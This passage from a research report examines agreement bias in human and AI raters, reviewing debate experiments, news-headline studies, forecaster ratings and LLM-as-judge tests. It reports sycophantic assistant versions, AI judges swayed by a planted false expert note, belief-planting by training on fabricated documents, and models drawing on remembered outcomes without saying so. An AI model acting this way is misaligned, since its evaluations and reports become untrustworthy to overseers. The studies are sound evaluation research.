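The same paper analyses another set of choices, in which the rater and the user were usually the same person. Anthropic had paid people to chat with a language model and pick the better of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which agreed more with the user. A regression on these features correctly predicted people's choices in 71.3% of the pairs it hadn't been fitted to. People were more likely to choose a reply if it was more truthful or agreed more with the user. Agreement was among the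 strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

This shows how much weight raters put on agreement, but the track-record benchmark also requires knowing how often the agreeing reply was right. There were no gold labels to show this, and the "truthful" feature was GPT-4's opinion. "Agreement" covered the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, so a reply that gave a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would have counted as agreeing, even though preferring that reply would not be a bias.

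### AI arguments about unfamiliar science

To find out whether people favour their own answers, researchers have to ask for those answers first. Rahman and colleagues did this with claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using subjects that most people know little about. They wrote 100 questions on ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. One question was whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them.

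Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one question. They chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and then chose again. Like Rahman and colleagues, the researchers compared debate between two copies of the model with consultancy by a single copy.

| | Consultancy (80 judges) | Debate (92 judges) |
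|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Started right, switched to wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Started wrong, switched to right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Average confidence before and after | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

A single consultant made judges much more confident but no more accurate. This is worrying for a ministry whose officials usually read one memo.

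Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, but this is weaker evidence that debate helped than it seems, because guessing again at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Better evidence comes from the 23 judges who changed their answer after a debate. Of these, 19 moved to the correct answer, whereas about 13 or 14 would have done so if switching had nothing to do with the truth. So the debates probably did help, but it is uncertain whether they helped more than consultancy, since judges' final accuracy was only 9 percentage points higher with debate and the standard error of that difference is nearly 8 points.

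Carro and colleagues also tested groups in other experiments in the series. When they combined the answers of three judges who had read the same debate, the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to the more confident judges raised this to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the question did not make them more accurate (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

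#### How much the judges favoured their first answers

In three of the experiments, judges answered the same question before and after a debate. The published percentages imply the following totals for these 324 judges.

| First answer | Judges | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 157 | 132 (84%) |
| Wrong | 167 | 58 (35%) |

Only 48.5% of the first answers were right, so agreement with a judge's first answer was no sign that an argument was correct, and the track-record benchmark is about zero. Yet 241 of the 324 judges (74%) ended with their first answer. Judges chose the correct side 84% of the time when it matched their first answer and 35% of the time when it didn't, a congeniality gap of 49 percentage points.

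Rahman and colleagues' judges were right more than 60% of the time at first, which justified some preference for their own answers. Here, nothing in the judges' record justified such a preference. They may have sincerely thought their first answers were better than guesses, but favouring those answers was still agreement bias.

The main alternative explanation is inertia. Carro and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without reading anything, so the 74% may be weak evidence of how people judged the arguments.

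Consultancy is closer to rating a single memo. A judge who keeps their first answer has either accepted congenial advice or rejected uncongenial advice. So if the consultant agrees with half the judges, the acceptance rate for congenial advice minus the rate for uncongenial advice is twice the share of judges who keep their first answer, minus 100%. Unlike the congeniality gap, this raw gap doesn't hold correctness constant. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges kept 63.4% of their answers, which gives a raw gap of 27 points and matches the direct count. In the newer experiment, 46 of 80 judges (57.5%) kept theirs, a raw gap of 15 points.

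The benchmark for these 80 judges is 2.5 points, the difference between the 51.25% of their first answers that were right and the 48.75% that were wrong. The result exceeds the benchmark by 12.5 points, but the standard error of that excess is about 16 points, so this is consistent with a large bias towards, no bias towards, or a bias against their own answers.

The choice of questions limits both results. Carro and colleagues picked unfamiliar subjects so that people would be split and nobody would know the answer. That makes the benchmark easy to calculate, but it also gave the judges little reason to care which answer was right. Someone who has campaigned against export controls might be much less willing to change a first answer. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists check them, and a few labels are debatable. For example, they marked as true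 the general statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

#### The same arguments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgements from AI models. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model released in 2025, answered 85% of the questions correctly before reading a debate and 79% afterwards. With a single consultant, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

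The model kept 85% of its first answers after consultancy, a raw gap of about 70 points. The benchmark was 69 points, because 84% of those answers were right and 16% wrong. By this rough measure, the model favoured its own answers about as much as their accuracy justified. It lost accuracy by changing answers that were right.

The researchers then instructed the model to hold either the true or the false general belief about each subject. Debates made both groups of judges more extreme. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the assigned belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. A single consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false. Across both groups, the raw gap after consultancy was 50 points, while the benchmark was 3.

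The instructions are a likely cause of this apparently huge agreement bias. The model was supposed to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

Results varied a lot between models. When models had no assigned belief, debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, was assigned false beliefs, it corrected some of them, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20%.

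AI judges on a panel can also influence one another's answers. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring a consensus reduced the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58% to 64%. Those judges had also been assigned different personalities, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models.

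### News headlines

Research on news has far more participants than research on AI advice, and most of it uses fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers. Its usual weakness is that researchers infer what people believe from their politics.

In *When Politics Trumps Truth* (2024), Schwalbe and colleagues showed real and fake political headlines to about 1,700 American adults, both supporters and opponents of Donald Trump, before the 2020 presidential election. People's belief in a headline, and their intention to share it, depended more on whether it suited their politics than on whether it was true. This pattern appeared at every level of education and reasoning ability.

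The participants erred more by rejecting true headlines they disliked than by believing false ones they liked. Rathje and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since paying people for accuracy mostly increased their belief in true headlines they disliked. These findings suggest that a ministry should worry at least as much about officials rejecting good policy memos as about them accepting bad ones.

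The finding that politics mattered more than truth should be read with care, because the size of each effect depends on the headlines used. Truth will seem to matter less if the fakes are hard to spot, and politics will seem to matter more if the headlines flatter one side and insult the other. With absurd fakes and mildly partisan headlines, truth might well matter more than politics to the same people. Comparing the two effects also doesn't show how much weight political agreement deserved, because people who can't check a story have to judge it by how well it fits their other beliefs, which their politics partly summarises.

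*Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, the 2024 meta-analysis, combines 31 experiments, so it depends less on any one set of headlines. It covers 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans, who correctly judged 69% of true headlines and 67% of false ones. Those averages give a *d*′ of about 0.93 and a *c* close to zero in the signal detection formulas. Overall, people could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well and had no general tendency to believe or doubt them.

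Agreement was linked to response bias, with people readier to call a headline true if it suited their politics. Truth sensitivity was higher among older people, Democrats and people who did well on tests of analytical thinking. In Rahman and colleagues' study of AI advice, agreement likewise clearly lowered judges' threshold for acceptance but had no clear effect on their ability to spot errors.

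Analytical thinkers also showed a larger effect of political agreement. A common explanation is that clever people are better at defending what they want to believe. Another possible explanation is that analytical thinkers were more accurate overall, and people whose beliefs are more often right should rely on them more, as the arithmetic of independent advisers showed. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to calculate separate benchmarks for analytical and less analytical people, using their own beliefs about each headline.

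A headline is also a poor substitute for advice because it makes one claim in a dozen words, usually with no argument, and doesn't recommend anything. Unlike an official who rejects a memo, a reader who rejects a headline has usually had no reasons to consider.

### Choosing whom to consult

Raters may also favour an adviser who shares their views on an unrelated subject. Marks and colleagues tested this in their 2019 paper *Epistemic Spillovers*. Participants repeatedly saw other people's political opinions and how well those people sorted geometric shapes into categories. Participants then sorted shapes themselves for money and chose whose answers to see.

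Marks and colleagues found in two separate samples that participants wrongly concluded that people who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes. Participants therefore consulted these people, even when the evidence showed that others were more skilled, and were also more influenced by their answers.

The right standard is unusually clear in this experiment. A shared political opinion is no evidence of skill with shapes, so it deserved no weight, and the participants had direct evidence of skill to use instead. They may still have sincerely believed that like-minded people were better at the task, as Zhang and Rand's Democrats mistakenly believed that members of their own party were better at judging headlines.

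However, the participants shared or opposed the adviser's political views, while the advice itself was about shapes and had no political slant. The experiment therefore shows a bias in choosing and trusting advisers, which could affect ratings of AI systems indirectly. For example, an official who disagrees with a chatbot's memo on taxation might then put less trust in its memo on shipping, a largely unrelated subject. A researcher can check for this by varying the order of the memos and seeing whether a memo the rater disagrees with lowers the rating of the next one.

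### Forecasters' explanations

Of these materials, written explanations of forecasts are the most like policy memos. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations from the last season of the forecasting tournament that ended in 2015. The raters were forecasters who had already made their own predictions on the same questions. They saw the text of each explanation but not the probability the writer had given, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5 using a checklist of good habits from the tournament's training, such as looking at how often similar events had happened.

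The average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast and 0.62 with the square root of the explanation's length, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring these figures shows that accuracy accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in ratings and length for about 38%, although longer explanations were no more accurate.

Luck explains part of the low figure for accuracy, because even an excellent forecast often gets a bad score on a single question. But the explanations contained more useful information than the raters found. GPT-4o scored the explanations for 60 features of reasoning, and a formula fitted to earlier seasons combined these scores into one, which had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy on the same forecasts.

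The raters did better at judging forecasters than at judging single forecasts. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations each, average ratings correlated with accuracy over the season at 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the AI-based score. The difference could be due to chance. Someone who rates ten memos by the same adviser will therefore learn much more about the adviser than about any single memo.

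The raters gave far too much weight to length, and too much to citing facts, compared with the weights that best predicted accuracy. They almost ignored extreme confidence, such as saying that an event definitely would or wouldn't happen, even though it was the strongest sign of a bad forecast after accounting for the other features. They also disagreed with each other a lot, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two people's ratings of the same explanations.

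Raters did somewhat better in a later experiment, in which forecasters rated how helpful other people's explanations were for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 explanations, the ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, slightly higher than the AI-based score's 0.16. They still correlated much more strongly with length, at 0.53. The two studies used different questions, people and measures of accuracy, so the improvement may not be due to the wording of the rating question. Still, the later result is a reason not to treat the earlier study's 0.07 as a fixed limit on human judgement.

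#### Testing these ratings for agreement bias

None of these correlations measures the effect of agreement, but the tournament collected most of the data needed to test for it. A rater's own forecast shows which outcome they expected, the writer's forecast shows which outcome the explanation supported, and the actual outcome provides the gold label. If the records link each rating to the rater's earlier forecast, a researcher could sort all 58,104 ratings into four groups, according to whether the explanation agreed with the rater's forecast and whether it was correct. The two regressions of the track-record benchmark would then show whether raters gave agreement more weight than it deserved.

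Length would have to be in both regressions, in case forecasters wrote more when they held the popular view.

Because the probabilities were hidden, raters couldn't have known whether some writers agreed with them, since some explanations list points on both sides and never reach a conclusion. The researcher could ask other people to guess each writer's forecast from the text and leave out the explanations where they guess badly.

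The forecasters were also reading the same news, so their errors were probably not independent. The benchmark accounts for this because it is based on how often agreeing explanations were right. But the rated explanations covered only 87 questions. If questions varied as much as in the earlier example, the benchmark's standard error would be about 4 points, so the data could reveal a bias of 10 points but probably not one of 5.

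Raters could also revise their own forecasts after giving a rating. Those revisions would show whether raters used explanations they disagreed with, which arguably matters more than how many points they gave those explanations.

### Ratings on topics without gold labels

A recent study of chatbots shows why gold labels are worth the effort. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three proposals with an AI assistant: stronger content moderation by social media companies, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. They instructed a second version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and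 gave the fourth no special instructions.

People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They gave it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without special instructions got 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust.

In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions. At the end, the objective version was still right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. Because this test had no human participants, it does not show that people prefer a less accurate adviser because it agrees with them.

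But the ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks. The question of whether a four-day week should be standard has no known answer, so nobody can tell whether the objective version was right when it disagreed with a participant. The same low rating could have come from someone who rightly trusted the assistant less after it raised a weak objection to a sound opinion, or from someone who wrongly dismissed a strong objection.

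As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, the instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its opinions. The objective version may have seemed cold, and a rating for respect is largely about manners. The study found no significant difference in respect, satisfaction or trust between the strongly sycophantic version and the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. If agreement itself were driving the ratings, the sycophantic version should have scored higher, because it agreed with users more often (90% of the time compared with 72% in one test). One possible reason it didn't is that the ordinary version already agreed so often that more agreement added little.

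People's confidence in their opinion fell after 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% of those with the version without special instructions. Because the questions had no known answers, it's impossible to tell whether these drops were improvements or losses, which would depend on who had been right.

A proper test would replace the three proposals with questions that have known answers, such as whether a particular trial of a four-day week reduced staff turnover, and would keep the assistant's tone the same whichever side it argued for.

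### How the sizes compare

Only the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues combine AI arguments, gold labels and each person's prior answer. In the table, the effect of agreement is the congeniality gap, which compares advice of equal correctness. For Rahman and colleagues' single consultant, it is therefore 23 points rather than the raw 27. The effect of correctness is how much more often judges accepted, or sided with, correct arguments than incorrect ones when agreement was the same.

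| | First answers right | Effect of agreement | Effect of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, one consultant | 61% | 23 points | 16 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63% | 40 points | 30 points |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 48% | 49 points | 19 points |

Agreement had the larger effect each time, as it did with Schwalbe and colleagues' headlines. The gap was about 24 points among Rathje and colleagues' unpaid participants, close to the gap for a single consultant.

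A lone consultant persuades many people to change their answers to whichever side it is arguing for. In a debate, the two sides' arguments partly cancel out, so the larger gaps after debates don't mean that debates make people more biased.

The judges' record justified most or all of the gap in Rahman and colleagues' test with a single consultant, but none of the gap in Carro and colleagues' debates. Unless inertia explains their result, the debates are the strongest sign of agreement bias among the experiments with AI arguments. Marks and colleagues' experiment is firmer evidence of this bias because political agreement was irrelevant to the task, but it tested how people chose an adviser.

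Neither direct test used policy memos or people whose job is to judge them. An official who has publicly defended export controls for ten years has more to lose by accepting a memo that argues against them than a volunteer who has just guessed whether a supersonic airliner ever flew. The official also knows far more about the subject, so both the bias and the benchmark could be larger.

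## Running the test on AI judges

Developers now often use language models instead of people to rate answers, and these AI judges can have agreement bias too. They are easier to test than officials in one respect, because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each in a new conversation unaffected by the earlier ones. A researcher can ask an official only once or twice, because asking officials what they believe may make them defend it.

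### Recording what a model believes

The test requires only a number that predicts what the model will answer, so it can be run without settling whether language models have beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for such a number in three settings, including predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they collected 16 outputs from a model, including stated probabilities and decisions such as whether to accept a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

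A model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of this underlying belief, especially in the strongest models, so a researcher can simply ask those models how likely they think an answer is. A single answer from a weak model may be mostly noise, and errors in the recorded beliefs make the bias look smaller than it is.

The judge should answer the question before it sees any memo, in a separate conversation. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes asking five times per case and averaging the probabilities. The wording should also vary, because some models rate any claim they are asked about as likely. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) checks for this by comparing a model's probability for a claim with its probability for the opposite claim.

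Suppose a judge gives a probability of 70% to "the payments raised enrolment" and 45% to "the payments did not raise enrolment". The second answer implies 55% for the first claim, so the best single estimate of the judge's belief is the average of 70% and 55%, or 62.5%. If a judge gives 60% to both statements, the average is of 60% and 40%, or 50%, so the judge has no belief that a memo could agree with.

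Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can shift while it reasons. If the judge will reason at length before rating a memo, it should reason at similar length before stating its belief. Otherwise the researcher may credit the memo with a change that the reasoning alone would have produced.

A further check is whether the model's decisions match the probabilities it gives. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares a probability given in one conversation with a decision made in another, and tests whether a roughly rational agent could have produced both. If a judge gives an 80% probability that the payments worked but then bets at even odds that they didn't, the 80% isn't much use as a prior.

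### Rating how persuasive an argument is

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether models can set their beliefs aside. They assembled 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, controlling which side each argument took, and had 15 models rate persuasiveness from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were single sentences with no evidence. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and the same sentence with "cannot" scored 6, although human raters gave both a 1.

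On harmful claims, the sentence denying the claim scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher on average, depending on the model. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric didn't remove the gap. In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the model wrote that the argument had no evidence but still gave it a high score.

These models' beliefs about bleach are mostly true, so their ratings might have followed the truth rather than the beliefs. To separate the two, the researchers invented a fictional Dr Soriel Anvik. They trained a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him and, separately, on 836 documents criticising him. After training on the praise, the model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After training on the criticism, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from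 1 to 7. The average shifts were much smaller, between about 1.0 and 1.7 points, and the training was unusually intensive, with up to 500 passes through the documents. But there are no facts about Anvik, so the trained beliefs must have moved the ratings.

But rating rhetoric is different from rating correctness. A judge of rhetoric should give its own beliefs no weight, as in the syllogism experiments. If the judges had been asked which sentence about bleach was true, a 6 and a 1 would have been good marks. Even the model trained on praise had some reason to think Anvik was smart, because it had read a thousand documents that said so and none that disagreed. The result should worry a ministry that uses AI to mark how well its staff argue. A ministry that wants to know whether memos are right needs conflict items, and well-known misinformation provides few because the models usually start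 with the correct answer.

A judge marking answers against an official answer key should also ignore its own beliefs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the key and asked 13 models to mark by it. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong answer in the key, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while its successor GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy hardly fell when the altered key matched what the judge already believed.

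Newer models may not all be as reliable as GPT-5. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 had the steepest decline of the models tested when the supplied text contradicted its existing knowledge. Researchers should therefore be wary of using an AI to compare ratings with gold labels, because it may mark conflict items by its own belief. A few lines of code can compare yes/no answers instead.

### When a judge prefers its own answer

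Self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answer, is closely related to agreement bias, and researchers have studied it more. A strong model should often choose its own answer because that answer is often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* with maths, general-knowledge and coding questions that had checkable answers. Eleven judges, all models from 2024, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first.

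Chen and colleagues then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In maths, when the largest Qwen judge, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

The two figures are compatible because the judge was seldom wrong. Suppose its own answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four. Then it is right in 96 of the 99 pairs where it chooses its own answer, so 97% of those choices are justified. The harmful rate is 75% because it is calculated only from the four conflict items, where the judge's own answer is wrong.

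Newer models also rate themselves highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Anthropic's Opus put its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked Opus first. The comparison relies on the other judges' opinions, so it can't show how much of the 1.22 places was a mistake.

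#### The hard-question objection

A high harmful rate may also be due to the difficulty of the questions. The questions a judge gets wrong are mostly ones it finds hard, and a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise the solution either. It would then often choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They kept the question and the better answer the same, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. If the judge chooses the other model's wrong answer just as often as its own, there is no self-preference. The table gives some results for general-knowledge questions. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

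| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% is an average over judges that differed widely. Some favoured other models' mistakes over their own, which offsets the clear self-preference of others, such as the two at the top of the table. Larger models tended to keep more of their measured bias.

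The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, having judges reason step by step before choosing. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

One weakness of the control is that the other model's mistake may be easier to spot than the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

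### The same control for beliefs

The hard-question objection applies equally to agreement bias. If an AI judge wrongly believes the payments failed and chooses the memo that says so, it may be favouring its belief, or it may be unable to tell good evidence on the subject from bad. To find out which, the researcher can replace that memo with a wrong one that doesn't match the judge's belief. This requires a question with at least three possible answers, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer.

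Suppose the question is whether the payments raised enrolment, lowered it or left it unchanged, and the correct answer is that they raised it. Some judges believe enrolment was unchanged, and others believe it fell. Each judge compares the correct memo with each wrong memo in separate conversations. The invented figures below are the shares of judges that choose the wrong memo.

| | Wrong memo says "unchanged" | Wrong memo says "lowered" |
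|---|---|---|
| Judges that believe "unchanged" | 60% | 45% |
| Judges that believe "lowered" | 50% | 55% |

Judges choose a wrong memo 57.5% of the time when it matches their belief and 47.5% of the time when it doesn't, so agreement accounts for only 10 percentage points. Both groups of judges are necessary because one wrong memo may be more convincing than the other. With both groups, each memo counts once as the match and once as the alternative.

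The researcher still has to compare those 10 points with the track-record benchmark, calculated from all the questions, not just the ones the judge got wrong. The memos should also come from a model that isn't one of the judges, so that self-preference doesn't add to the effect.

The Anvik experiment suggests a design that would be impossible with people. A researcher could take two copies of one model and train one to believe that the payments worked and the other that they didn't, choosing at random which copy gets the true belief on each question. The copies would start with the same abilities, so yes/no questions would be enough. Half the trained beliefs would be wrong, so a copy's belief would be no evidence about the right answer. Training the beliefs would also avoid the problem with Carro and colleagues' AI judges, which were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view. Heavy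 training can change more than the intended belief, though, so the researcher should check that both copies still do equally well on unrelated questions.

### Remembered outcomes

An AI judge may remember the outcome of a resolved question from its training. One precaution is to use only questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends.

Developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable, however. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, that answered that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it gave the correct date of their mid-November meeting. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. The release date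 is a safer limit because a version's training is finished by then, provided nobody has since added recent news to its standing instructions.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 asking a model to predict, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer the tester could already know in 2025 was "no". Researchers should use only questions whose answers could have turned out either way by the time of the test.

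Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and some after. The models did much better on the earlier ones. Instructing them to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. Their written reasoning didn't help in spotting the problem, since it rarely mentioned later events even when the forecasts evidently drew on them.

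A comparison between two models suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the worse scores on later questions. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23.

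A researcher can test for recall by asking about the outcome without the memo or any background that would help the model work it out. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had exceeded 2%. They measured how often a model scored a strong-growth quarter higher than a weak-growth one. Random guessing would give 50%, but models trained only on earlier text reached up to 64%, because some eras had more growth than others and the models' answers happened to follow that pattern. Six of seven modern models beat a comparison model that couldn't have known the answers.

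A judge can beat chance without remembering any outcomes, so researchers should compare its score with that of a model released before the results came out. Suppose a judge gets 64% of outcomes right from only the name and date of each trial. A score of 62% from the older model on the same prompts would suggest that the judge is mostly guessing well, while 50% would suggest that it remembers some outcomes. The two models should be of similar ability, because otherwise a difference in scores could reflect skill.

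### Judges that can search

A judge with web access can look up the outcome of any resolved question, so the researcher should analyse its results separately and preferably test it on questions that haven't resolved yet. The researcher should record the judge's belief before it searches, after it searches without a memo, and after it reads the memo. Otherwise the researcher will mistake a belief the judge formed from the search results for one it already held.

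A judge that can check the facts may still not follow them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to see whether another AI had completed a task. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly but still failed the work.

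In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These judges were also more likely to defer when they had investigated longer. The experiment doesn't measure agreement bias, because the judges were biased towards somebody else's opinion rather than their own. It does show that a researcher must remove reviewers' comments from the material before testing a judge.

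A judge that searches for evidence may look mainly for support for what it already believes. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for this that doesn't need the right answers. If a judge weighs evidence properly, its starting belief shouldn't predict which way that belief will move. Across many questions on which it starts 70% confident, its confidence should rise on some and fall on others, and still average 70% at the end. In the paper's experiments, models' beliefs tended instead to move further in the direction they already leaned, and the models that did this more were less accurate on forecasting questions. Known answers are still useful, because a judge may have been too cautious to begin with. If the answers it is 70% confident in prove right 80% of the time, a rise to 80% is an improvement.

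### When an AI judge can stand in for people

If the ministry wants an AI to screen its memos, it needs to test only that AI and doesn't need human raters. The result applies only to the version and instructions tested. AI judges are also useful for trying out materials before an experiment with people, for instance to find memos with obvious mistakes.

We can't assume that an AI judge's bias is the same size as officials' bias. The AI judge starts with different beliefs and is right on different questions, so it has its own benchmark. It can also respond differently to advice it agrees with, as the ratings of the two sentences about bleach showed.

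Using many AI judges doesn't solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together the judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. AI judges can also agree for reasons that people don't share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour didn't.

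The only way to justify substituting an AI for officials is to give the AI and a sample of officials the same questions and memos. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It asks models whether a reply to someone's post would change that person's view, then checks their answers against what the person reported. For agreement bias, the AI should match the officials in how far their ratings exceed the benchmark and in which memos they accept. If both exceed it by 10 points but on different memos, the AI's result on a new set of memos is weak evidence about the officials. An AI that imitates particular people needs the same check. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, it was right more often than the people it was imitating, so it can't have reproduced all their mistakes.

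## How resolvable questions differ from strategic ones

A test on resolved questions shows how raters judge advice on questions like "Will this bill pass by June?" The ministry also needs to know how its officials judge memos on *strategic questions*, such as "Should the country slow the development of AI?" A strategic question is about a large, one-off decision. Nobody observes what would have happened under the alternatives, so no answer is ever confirmed.

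The table lists six differences between these questions. "Too low" means that the test probably understates raters' bias on strategic questions.

| Difference | Will the bill pass by June? | Should the country slow AI development? | Bias measured in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Months | Decades | Too low |
| Unseen alternatives | A vote settles the question | Nobody sees the policy the country rejected | Probably too low |
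| Ambiguity | The question names a bill and a date | "Slow" could mean a licence, a tax or a ban | Probably too low |
| Stakes | Usually modest | Possibly enormous | Uncertain |
| Value content | Little | A lot | Too low |
| Personal commitment | Most people have none | Some people have built careers on one answer | Probably too low |

These directions are all tentative because most of the evidence for them comes from studies that weren't about policy advice. The way researchers choose questions can also inflate the measured bias.

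### Answers that come late or never

People's confidence seems to fall more slowly than their accuracy as they look further ahead. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a New York Fed analysis of decades of professional economic forecasts. The forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident about conditions a year or two away.

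This would increase agreement bias even if an official judged every memo in the same way. Suppose an official is 80% sure of each of their answers, and a computer randomly picks which side each memo argues. If the official judges memos only by those beliefs, they give memos they agree with an 80% chance of being right and memos they disagree with a 20% chance, a gap of 60 points. If the official is right on 75% of questions about the next few months, the gap should be 50 points (75 − 25), so the bias is 10 points. If they are right on only 60% of questions about the next 20 years, the gap should be 20 points (60 − 40), so the bias is 40 points.

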